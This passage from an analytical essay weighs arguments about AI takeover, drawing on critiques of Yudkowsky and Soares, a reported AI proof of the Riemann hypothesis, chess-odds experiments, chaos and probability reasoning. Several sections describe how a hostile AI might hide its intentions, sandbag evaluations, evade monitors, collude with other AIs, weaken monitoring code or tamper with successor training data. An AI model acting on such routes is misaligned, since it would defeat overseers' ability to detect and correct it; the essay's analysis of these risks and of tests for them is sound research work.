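Barnett and colleagues find the book's theory too vague to test and complain that a third of the book is fiction, while Kraus examines the fiction and finds its details implausible. Anyone who warns of an unfamiliar danger faces this difficulty. Readers will ask how the danger could arise if the writer gives no mechanism, and will pick out the weakest step in any mechanism the writer does give. Each added detail also makes the whole story less probable, even if it makes it easier to picture.

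Alexander, who is himself worried about AI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made this worse for themselves. He writes that every dramatic twist gives readers another chance to say that it sounds crazy. He particularly dislikes the technique that makes Sable suddenly much cleverer when it runs on more chips. If Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like it, he argues, they should defend it at length, because it separates their view from that of people who expect many AIs to improve gradually. Otherwise, he sees no reason to include it. But he is equally impatient with people who refuse to consider a danger without an exact mathematical model of it, since they have no such model of AI entrenching biases and worry about that anyway.

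In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose a story that was especially slow and easy to understand from among the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped from the beginning almost to the end. They thought this was entirely plausible but that readers would find it harder to believe. The story is therefore a compromise between what they expect and what they think readers will accept, so finding a weak step in it does not refute their forecast.

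Like Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, the story doesn't have to be a forecast to show that a takeover is possible, but it can show this only if its steps could work against people trying to stop them.

### What a general theory can predict

A theory can leave out the details and still make predictions that people can test. Seismologists cannot say when or where the next large earthquake will strike, but they have a formula for how often earthquakes of each size occur:

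log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes in a region of at least magnitude M over some period, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so each one-point increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. If a region had 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in a century, seismologists would expect about ten of magnitude 6 or more and one of magnitude 7 or more. They can check the formula on small earthquakes long before a large one comes.

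A theory that intelligence brings power could make testable predictions without naming the technology that a superintelligence would use. It should imply that more capable AI systems achieve more of their aims in the world, and researchers can look for this among systems too weak to threaten anyone.

Extending such a pattern beyond what people have observed can lead to overestimates or underestimates. A short fault cannot produce a magnitude 8 earthquake, whatever the formula suggests, and intelligence might similarly stop adding power at some level. Intelligence might also add very little power until it passes a threshold. Kraus suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may have a threshold in mind, since humans far surpassed chimpanzees once human brains had grown several times larger. If so, weak results from today's systems would not refute them. But if they dismiss weak results for this reason,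 they cannot treat strong results as ordinary confirmation without saying where the threshold lies.

### Claims about a point of no return

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little help from tests because people can try out ideas for controlling AI only before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work after that point, on the first attempt. Kraus reports that they compare this to a spacecraft that engineers have tested only on Earth and expect to survive near Mars.

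People may, however, be able to rehearse parts of an outcome even if they cannot rehearse all of it. Engineers do this with spacecraft by putting them in vacuum chambers, shaking them as a rocket would and exposing them to extreme cold. Spacecraft still fail, but they would fail far more often without these tests.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between before and after. They give the example of Microsoft, which no one could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to go through a long stage like this, when people can see and correct what goes wrong. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to become more intelligent over many generations. The last generation might easily defeat unenhanced people, but earlier generations would have given people plenty of chances to notice problems.

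Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to people trying to enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, they will one day act together to kill their masters. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer, but the genetically enhanced humans in their own analogy do not exist either. Both analogies depend on whether the creatures would reveal their intentions as they grow. A long intermediate stage gives people a lot of information about what AI can do, but if the AI has reason to hide what it would do later, they learn much less about that.

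Replies to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum make a similar point. One commenter argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so both sides should expect a lack of evidence from weaker ones. When researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, the commenter added, critics dismiss it as artificial, even though the experiment was only meant to show that it was plausible. In the commenter's view, a sound logical argument is a reason for concern in itself. That is right, but how much concern is reasonable still depends on whether the premises are true, and several of them are empirical.

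Elsewhere in the discussion, two people tried to settle a related disagreement with a bet. One was willing to stake up to $10,000 against the rapid arrival of transformative AI. The other pointed out that money would be worthless after extinction or limitless abundance, so the person expecting upheaval would have to receive the money first and pay it back with interest if the world carried on as usual. The sceptic calculated that, with investments growing at 7.5% a year, the repayment in 2035 would have to be 1.92 times the money lent in 2026 to make the bet worthwhile, or 2.56 times if the chance of repayment was only 75%. They had not agreed terms when the exchange ended. A bet like this shows how confident people are, but it cannot show who is right until the date arrives.

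### After the Riemann hypothesis

Kraus noted in December 2025 that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, by the time its story begins. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. Alpöge and Claude wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

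Few people expected the proof so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were still expecting a proof in about 2035, and in July had expected it in the 2040s. This weakens the hope that people will foresee dangerous abilities. Even if AI improves gradually, it may pass a particular threshold years before anyone is ready.

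Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 15%. He also predicted that the methods behind the proof would make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Barnett and colleagues had asked for this kind of prediction, about systems that come before superintelligence. The prediction would be wrong if AI remained poor for years at many easily tested tasks outside mathematics and programming.

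Williams thinks the ability to prove hard theorems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, and an AI that has it might still struggle to plan a wedding. Even if Yudkowsky is right, an AI could not practise taking control of the world thousands of times with a clear score after each attempt. It might become superb at breaking into computers, which it can practise, while remaining a mediocre judge of how governments will react.

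In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that the proof is encouraging because AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the wider world. Snider notes that Claude worked for weeks with little supervision and apparently did not try to steal someone else's solution. A commenter asked how this kind of research differs from independent action, apart from the lack of a robot body. Nobody in the story detects Sable's escape, so an uneventful November is only weak evidence against the story.

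The real events differed from the story in some ways. Sable worked alone for a single night, whereas Alpöge guided Claude towards the right approach over several weeks before it surpassed him. People were also more alert than those in the story, as Kraus had expected. The European Union had an AI law, and an international scientific report had already discussed loss of control. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Timothy Gowers quickly gave public warnings about what the proof meant for safety. Snider also mentions security procedures that followed an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which suggests people were learning from at least some shocks.

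But this awareness had not stopped the companies from building more capable systems. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and, by Williams's count, 706 other significant results in October. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof came from a model Anthropic had not released, so most people learned what the model could do only when the work was finished. The story was closer to the truth here, since Galvanic also tests Sable privately. Mathematicians could check the proof line by line within a day, but there is no comparable way to check what an AI would do with more power.

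### What to watch for

Other observations could count for or against the takeover argument while people are still in control. None would be conclusive alone.

| What to measure as AI improves | Would support the argument | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and influence that an AI gains against capable rivals, from the same starting resources | Each more capable model gains much more | Gains level off while test scores keep rising |
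| Performance on long tasks without a quick way to check success | It improves along with mathematics and programming | It falls further behind |
| Rounds of experiments needed to develop a new device | The number drops sharply | It stays close to what human teams need |
| Staged attempts at sabotage while people and other AIs keep watch | More attempts succeed | The watchers catch a growing share |
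| Cooperation between AIs from different developers against their users' instructions | They help one another hide it | They report one another |
| Safety measures developed on one model and used on the next | They often fail without warning | They usually keep working |

The measurements in the first row bear most directly on whether an AI can turn its cognitive ability into power. Researchers could give successive models $10,000 and six months each to run a small business. But a takeover would meet resistance, whereas customers want a business to succeed if it sells them something useful. A better test would include opponents who know what the AI is trying to do and have weaker AI systems to help them. If each new generation won more easily, even when it started with fewer resources, this would be evidence for the general argument, whatever methods the AI used.

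The sabotage tests would show whether the defences Kraus recommends can keep up with a more powerful AI. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to read everything the powerful AI writes and remembers. Researchers can instruct that AI to hide a forbidden task from these monitors and count how often it succeeds, so they don't have to wait for an AI that tries to deceive them unprompted.

An AI that wanted to deceive them might fail such a test on purpose. Researchers could look for this by training the model to do well at the task, or by checking whether its score is oddly low for a model that does well at similar tasks. If the most capable AIs can hide their abilities from these checks too, a low score will be much weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

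## Whether greater intelligence overcomes a weaker starting position

An AI that wanted control would begin without land, an army or factories, while the people opposing it would have plenty of each. Similarly, a strong chess player can "give odds" to a weaker one by starting without some pieces. The handicap that makes the match even shows how large a disadvantage the stronger player's extra skill can offset.

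### Chess with missing pieces

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), titotal, a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100, tested how many pieces the chess program Stockfish 14 would have to give up for titotal to win. Stockfish was rated about 3550, so titotal would have roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning from an equal position. titotal set the program to its highest level on Lichess, a free chess website, and removed some of its pieces before each game.

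Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen, and won about half when it played without its two bishops. When it played without one rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal got a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one. Stockfish won every game when it was missing only a knight.

The usual scoring values a rook at 5 points and a bishop at 3, so playing without a rook should be almost as large a handicap as playing without two bishops. titotal thinks it was a much smaller handicap for Stockfish because a rook starts in the corner and does little until the board has opened up. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. People might have the same trouble using some of their advantages over an AI. An army is of little use in the first months of a conflict if nobody knows that there is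 a conflict or where to send the army.

titotal's winning method was to exchange pieces. At queen odds, titotal started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once each side had lost its knights and bishops, the score would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

Winning with an extra piece takes some understanding of chess. As a child, titotal often lost to a chess-playing father who started without his queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece by accident.

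titotal's target was the argument that details don't matter because a much smarter opponent always finds a way. Anyone who reasoned like that about Stockfish would have expected it to win without its queen, and it hardly ever did.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish's developers had not designed it for games like these, but volunteers who work on another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, built a version of Leela for them. They started with an ordinary Leela network and a setting called contempt, which makes the program expect weaker replies. They then had it play knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players, and used those games to train a specialised network (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024).

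Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives results from before and after the switch to a specialised network. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played six fast games against the ordinary network, which started without a knight. He won four, drew one and lost one. That December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with an almost identical rating, played ten games against the specialised network at the same speed and handicap. He drew four and lost six.

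Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast chess players in the world, did no better against the chess engine Leela. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a very fast match when Leela played without a queen, but lost 14–2 when it played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook.

People do better in slower games. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem, the strongest of them an international master, played against Leela. Each player had an extra rook and 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five, while playing up to 12 opponents at once on a home computer. Every human who won scored at least 97% for accuracy, measured against Stockfish.

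Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest with a larger handicap. Leela gave up its queen in return for one knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games. Several grandmasters tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, among the world's best at this speed, won the prize by 20 points to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day.

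| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time for the human | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (ordinary network) | Navara | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 25% |
| Knight (specialised network) | Liang | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 80% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 75% |
| Rook | Players up to international master | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 71% |
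| Queen for a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes plus 1 second per move | 41% |

These results change what titotal's experiment means. titotal, rated about 1100, nearly always beat Stockfish when starting a queen ahead. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a person now has to be close to international master strength, or about 2400, to break even in fast games against the version of Leela trained to play without a queen. The fast clock probably explains some of the difference, but the Navara and Liang matches suggest that the training explains a lot of it.

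An ordinary engine chooses the move that does best against the strongest possible reply. If it has no queen, every move loses to the strongest replies, so this method gives little reason to prefer a trap to a quiet exchange that leads to a hopeless ending. The specialised Leela picks moves that people tend to answer badly. Lichess compares this to playing rock, paper, scissors against someone who nearly always plays rock. The best choice is paper every time, even though an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors. Leela similarly avoids exchanges even when doing so makes its position worse. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that playing the best moves matters much less at odds than keeping up the tension, which can mean sacrificing a couple of pawns as well.

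More calculation can make a chess engine play worse if it assumes a stronger opponent than the one it faces. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who was unsure of the details, wrote that the specialised network used to play worse when it searched further ahead, because it found the refutations of its best ideas. Human opponents would often have missed those refutations.

titotal measured how well one chess program coped without a queen, but Leela, with the right training, copes far better. Researchers who put today's AI systems in a weak position and watch them fail could similarly underestimate what a system with the right training would do. But Leela's training needed an imitation of human players to practise against. An AI could get plenty of practice at guessing how one person will answer an email, but nobody has a good imitation of a government that has just found an AI in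 its defence ministry's computers.

The specialised Leela also loses if the handicap is large enough. Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary chess games ever, beat it after about nine attempts when it started without its knights and bishops. More time also helps people. Leela Chess Zero estimates from the games at rook odds that the slow clock was worth about 600 rating points to human players. If the same is true outside chess, people with months to consider each of an AI's moves would be much harder to beat than people with minutes.

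A stronger player's blind spots help its opponent less than one might expect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a blocked position that a person can easily see is a draw but that Stockfish rates as winning for White. Such positions are rare in real games, so Stockfish still beats everyone. People would have to find an AI's blind spots before they needed to use them against it.

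The players in these matches could not use engines of their own. But in a conflict with an AI, people would use any other AI they could trust, and titotal suggests that a weaker system that cooperates with people might defeat a stronger one that does not.

titotal is also careful about how far the comparison goes. Outside chess, the more intelligent side can keep secrets, invent things and persuade its opponent's allies to defect, and nobody can bribe a bishop on a chessboard. Against that, the handicap could be far larger than a queen. If people caught a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on those people for electricity, and titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to your data centre.

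A chess player has to move when the clock starts, but an AI could gain money and trust first, like the patient AIs in Karnofsky's scenario. Its handicap could be much smaller by the time people noticed than when its developers switched it on.

### What nobody can foresee

Leela can win without a queen partly because nothing on a chessboard happens by chance. In other settings, even a perfect planner may be unable to predict very far ahead. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that a superintelligence would hardly improve on people at very easy tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, or at tasks too hard for either to do well. Predicting a chaotic system can be that hard, because tiny uncertainties grow exponentially.

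Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round posts, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball is slightly off its expected path, it meets the curved side of a post at a slightly different angle, and by the next post it is further off. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least:

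2 × gap between posts / radius of a post = 2 × 5 / 2 = 5

Suppose the error starts at 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it is 5^12 times larger, or about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a post, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it. Two bounces later the error would be about 61 centimetres, wider than an ordinary pinball table.

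Better instruments extend predictions only a little. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would raise that to only 12, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from going much further. AI Impacts adds that some predictions remain possible in chaotic systems, such as statistics about the motion.

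In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman believe that long-term planning has a similar limit. In their example, a sophisticated weather model predicts the next few days much better than a simple rule, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until both do about as well as guessing the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. On this view, an AI engineer would be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive might be only slightly better, if at all.

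Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If raw intelligence were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from about 0.4 in the smallest firms, so intelligence may still matter. Boards might also choose leaders for their connections or confidence, but Barak and Edelman doubt that companies would overlook cleverer candidates, given how much they pay the ones they choose. Differences among Swedish men may also be a poor guide to an AI far outside the human range.

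Barak and Edelman then imagine one company run entirely by AI, and another with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. The AI chief executive might propose something like a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be justified only by working through an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman think such plans would seldom work outside a game, because somebody would do something unexpected. They therefore think an AI with long-term goals would have no overwhelming advantage over people helped by AI systems that only do short tasks. A reader objected that only one such plan has to work, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every plan fails.

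### Steering instead of predicting

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible to carry out, it would have stopped people too. It adds that people can avoid chaotic systems or control them. For example, a double pendulum, with one rod hanging from the end of another, swings unpredictably, but shaking it fast enough makes it stand upright.

Heninger's pinball table shows why control can be much easier than prediction. If a player could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow to no more than half a millimetre before the next nudge. The player could then keep the ball between the posts indefinitely without ever looking more than one bounce ahead.

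Real pinball players can't touch the ball like that, so they avoid the chaotic part of the table. Heninger says professionals catch the ball on a flipper, wait, and aim at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made a similar point, that people try to forecast the weather but also find ways to cope with whatever comes. A farmer with a barn and an irrigation system can do well without knowing whether it will rain in August.

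Steering events still requires an AI to see what is happening, respond in time and survive small mistakes. An AI that ran a business could check its sales every hour and change its prices, and a bad week would cost it only money. But it couldn't quietly undo an attack on a power grid. People who noticed would start looking for the culprit, and an AI that had misjudged them might not get another chance. Unpredictability therefore hinders a takeover most when the plan depends on a long chain of secret, irreversible steps. A patient AI that kept itself useful and took opportunities as they came would need much less foresight.

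Many of those opportunities would involve short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or designing a working device. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at such work. They argue that people would be protected because they would have short-task AI too, which is reassuring as long as it remains loyal to them. When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial and reward, had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it to build agents that finish much longer jobs, so the line between short-term and long-term AI is now harder to draw.

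### Small groups that defeated large ones

In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's fight against a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The regiment would certainly lose, but the modern army already has its tanks and aircraft, and an AI would have to get hold of some first.

The AI's situation at the beginning is closer to that of a modern engineer alone in the Stone Age. She would know about steel and antibiotics, but to make steel she would need ore, charcoal, a furnace, several helpers, and someone to feed her while she looked for them. She might come to rule the region or die of an infected cut in her first winter.

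An AI would start in a better position than the engineer because people have already built the furnaces. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could run on human computers, take control of human machines and use existing DNA laboratories until it had something better. It also points out that a few humans started out naked on the savannah, and their descendants built a technological civilisation. But that took a very long time, and no other species understood what was happening well enough to interfere.

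The book's comparison with the Aztecs facing guns, which Quirk also quotes, leaves out much of what happened. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell within two and a half years. Although the Spanish had guns, the Aztecs drove them out of the city in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of them. Cortés returned with tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. Meanwhile, smallpox killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor.

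The smallpox that weakened the Aztecs was luck and did not depend on how intelligent the Spanish were, although an AI might be able to cause an epidemic on purpose. Cortés's allies are a more useful guide to what an AI could do. He did not need to outnumber the Aztecs with his own soldiers because he found people with their own reasons to help him, and an AI might find similar help among rival companies and governments. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, who knew they were helping foreigners, people who helped an AI might believe they were working for an ordinary business.

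A list of well-known conquests makes small expeditions look more successful than they usually were, because commanders like Cortés are famous for having won. In 1528 another Spanish commander, Pánfilo de Narváez, marched about 300 men into Florida with weapons similar to Cortés's but without powerful allies. Only four of them reached Mexico alive, eight years later.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites the Normans as a group that needed only a modest lead. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated the army of a much larger kingdom that was not used to fighting heavy cavalry. They then took over the land, the courts and the church, which kept the old English elite from regaining power. But the Normans already had a duchy and a fleet, and the English had fought off a Norwegian invasion less than three weeks earlier.

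These cases are good evidence that wealth and a large population do not keep a society safe. They are weaker evidence about AI, because all the conquerors arrived with soldiers. The cases are comparable to an AI that already had a small army and some human allies, but not to one with only an internet connection.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that comparisons between humans and AI should focus on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. They argue that people should study how technology has changed humanity's power in order to understand AI. Barak and Edelman similarly explain Newton's greater scientific achievements by noting that he lived later than Archimedes and had more knowledge to build on, without assuming that he was cleverer.

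Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in both.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, makes fun of the complaint that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that size could likewise mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is a meaningless idea. It doesn't answer the point about power, because Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that an AI was vastly more intelligent than any human and still ask what it could make happen.

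The AI Futures Project's reply is stronger on the supposed limits of human skill. The group points out that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified amateurs who did better, and then found that teams of these amateurs with simple software did better still. The group sees no reason why the limit should lie exactly where people are now, but it concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

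The two sides disagree about how quickly people will give AI real responsibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be slow where mistakes can do serious harm, because courts, insurers and hospitals that use predictions to make decisions about people still rely mostly on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project answers that the most eager users will determine how fast this happens. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for help with clinical decisions, without waiting for their hospitals to choose an official tool. It also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

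These figures show that AI can quickly come into use in important settings, but they are little evidence of how much power it has there. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. If the chatbot could send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, it would have more power without being any more intelligent.

### What people give an AI to start with

The same model can therefore start from very different positions. In one company it might draft emails that an employee reads and sends. In another it might hold the administrator's passwords, pay suppliers and run the warehouse robots. A hostile AI in the first company would have to deceive somebody before it could do anything, while one in the second could act immediately. Each new permission strengthens the AI's starting position, and people may grant most of these permissions before they know that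 it is hostile.

How easily people can revoke an AI's permission matters as much as the permission itself. A company that keeps trained staff and working backups can cut off an AI's access in an afternoon. If it has dismissed everyone who knew how to run its warehouse, it may hesitate for weeks, and an AI that expected this could take more risks.

People also need to find out what an AI is doing in time to use their greater resources against it. The players in Jerusalem could see the whole board and had 90 minutes to use their extra rook. A security team that reviews an AI's actions once a month gives it up to a month to act before anyone responds.

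AI companies are likely to give their systems some of the strongest starting positions. The AI Futures Project expects these companies to be among the most important users of advanced AI, because they know how to use it, face little regulation and want faster research. An AI that does its developer's research would have no land, army or factories, but it would work inside the organisation best placed to stop it. It may have access to the code that monitors it, the experiments that test it and the data that will train its successor.

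## How unknown routes and detailed stories affect the probability

An AI doing research inside an AI company might weaken the code that monitors it, tamper with the data that trains its successor, or do something nobody at the company has imagined. To estimate how likely a takeover is, a forecaster has to combine all these possibilities, including the unimagined ones, into a single probability. People find a single vivid story more believable than they should, and they underestimate the chance that at least one of many duller stories will come true.

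### Why details lower the probability

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. But the combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

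Another of their experiments helps explain why people make this mistake. They told students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58% of the students chose it. When the question was about one man having a heart attack and a different man being over 55, only 29% got it wrong. Age helps to explain a heart attack, so the two facts make a better story when they are about the same person.

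Takeover stories have the same appeal, because each step gives a reason for the next. Suppose a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole story comes true is:

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

A seventh step at 80% would lower the probability to about 21%. The general claim that an AI somehow takes control must be at least as probable as any detailed version, since it includes all of them.

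In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the question about Poland to warn readers about futurists who add many details to their predictions. His own nanotechnology story is also detailed, but he offers it only as an example, which Tversky and Kahneman would allow. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that something was feasible, but were highly misleading as the main way of judging probabilities.

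They also noticed that scenarios make a successful plan seem more likely than an equally probable failure, because a careful plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. A reader gripped by the story of Sable may therefore underrate the small accidents that could have exposed Sable, while one who finds the story far-fetched may underrate the many other things it could have tried.

### When multiplying gives too low an answer

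Yudkowsky thinks people who have learned to distrust long stories often overcorrect, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied 74%.

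Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable at the start, but he criticizes Silver for not allowing for what people would learn along the way. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a very strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weaker one, with a 45% chance of passing each. His initial chance of passing any single stage would be 50%, as Silver assumed, but his chance of passing all six would be about 8%. If he passed the first four, he would probably be the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two would be about 68%.

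The same reasoning applies to takeover. An AI that had already deceived its developer, copied itself and rented a laboratory would probably be very capable or have very careless opponents. Either would make its next step more likely to succeed than it seemed at the start.

Yudkowsky describes two other errors. The first is forgetting that there may be several ways to complete a step. If an AI had two independent methods for each of its six steps, and each method had an 80% chance of working, it would have a 96% chance of completing each step and a 78% chance of completing the whole plan. The second is avoiding extreme probabilities. If each step had a 98% chance, the plan would work 89% of the time, but someone uncomfortable going above 80% for any step would estimate 26%. A sceptic can lower the estimate further by dividing the story into more steps.

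*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the stronger claim that this method gives systematically low answers to questions such as whether AI will take over. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, such calculations may be especially persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy.

Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's post objected to the name. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so any fallacy lies in the numbers used. One commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters used the method all the time. Another saw no evidence that the mistake was common, and worried more about crude models making people overconfident.

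They also thought Yudkowsky was unfair to the blogger Jeff Kaufman when he called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them later, and Kaufman had multiplied the chances of about thirty things going right. He responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and a commenter who read it judged that Kaufman had not made the errors. Yudkowsky's supporters did have one good example, which was that if preservation went well against long odds, cryonics had probably become a large and successful industry, and that would make revival more likely too.

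The critics are right that the label cannot replace an argument. Anyone who thinks a multiplied estimate is too low should be able to say which step has the wrong number or which alternative the estimate leaves out.

### Adding up many routes

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) answered the complaint that an AI takeover requires a long series of events. He argued that there are several pathways, any one of which might be enough, so people have to deal with all of them. An AI might gain a decisive advantage because the world already had enough spare computing power to run millions of copies of it. AIs might design ever faster computers or ever more intelligent AIs. Or people might gradually give AIs control of most of society.

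Two years later, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, added that an AI would not need to be superintelligent to take over if it had the particular abilities required. It also might not have to escape. A company could release it to make money, or keep it as an adviser. If its advice had never been wrong, no employee would risk their job by ignoring it. Sotala agreed with critics that each single scenario was overloaded with details, and hoped that a range of scenarios would answer them.

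If there are ten routes, each has a 5% chance of working, and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

However, if the routes all work or all fail together, the chance is only 5%, the same as for one route. It could be as high as 50% if no two of them could both work. Something like this might happen if closing one route opened another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes such a trade-off, in which allowing only governments and trusted groups to use the best models would reduce some dangers but increase the danger that a few people gain too much power.

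The same ten numbers can therefore give a total anywhere between 5% and 50%. Small errors also build up, as they do when people multiply the probabilities of steps. If each route really has a 1% chance but a forecaster gives each one 5% because she is reluctant to go lower, she will get 40% when the right answer is less than 10%.

Counting routes doesn't help much either, because people can divide them as finely as they like. Sotala's summary table lists two levels of advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, and a choice between one AI and several. Picking one option of each kind gives 324 scenarios. Most differ from another scenario in only one respect, so they are nowhere near 324 separate chances of disaster. Many also end in a catastrophe that people survive and contain, and those should not count towards loss of control.

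### When the routes share a cause

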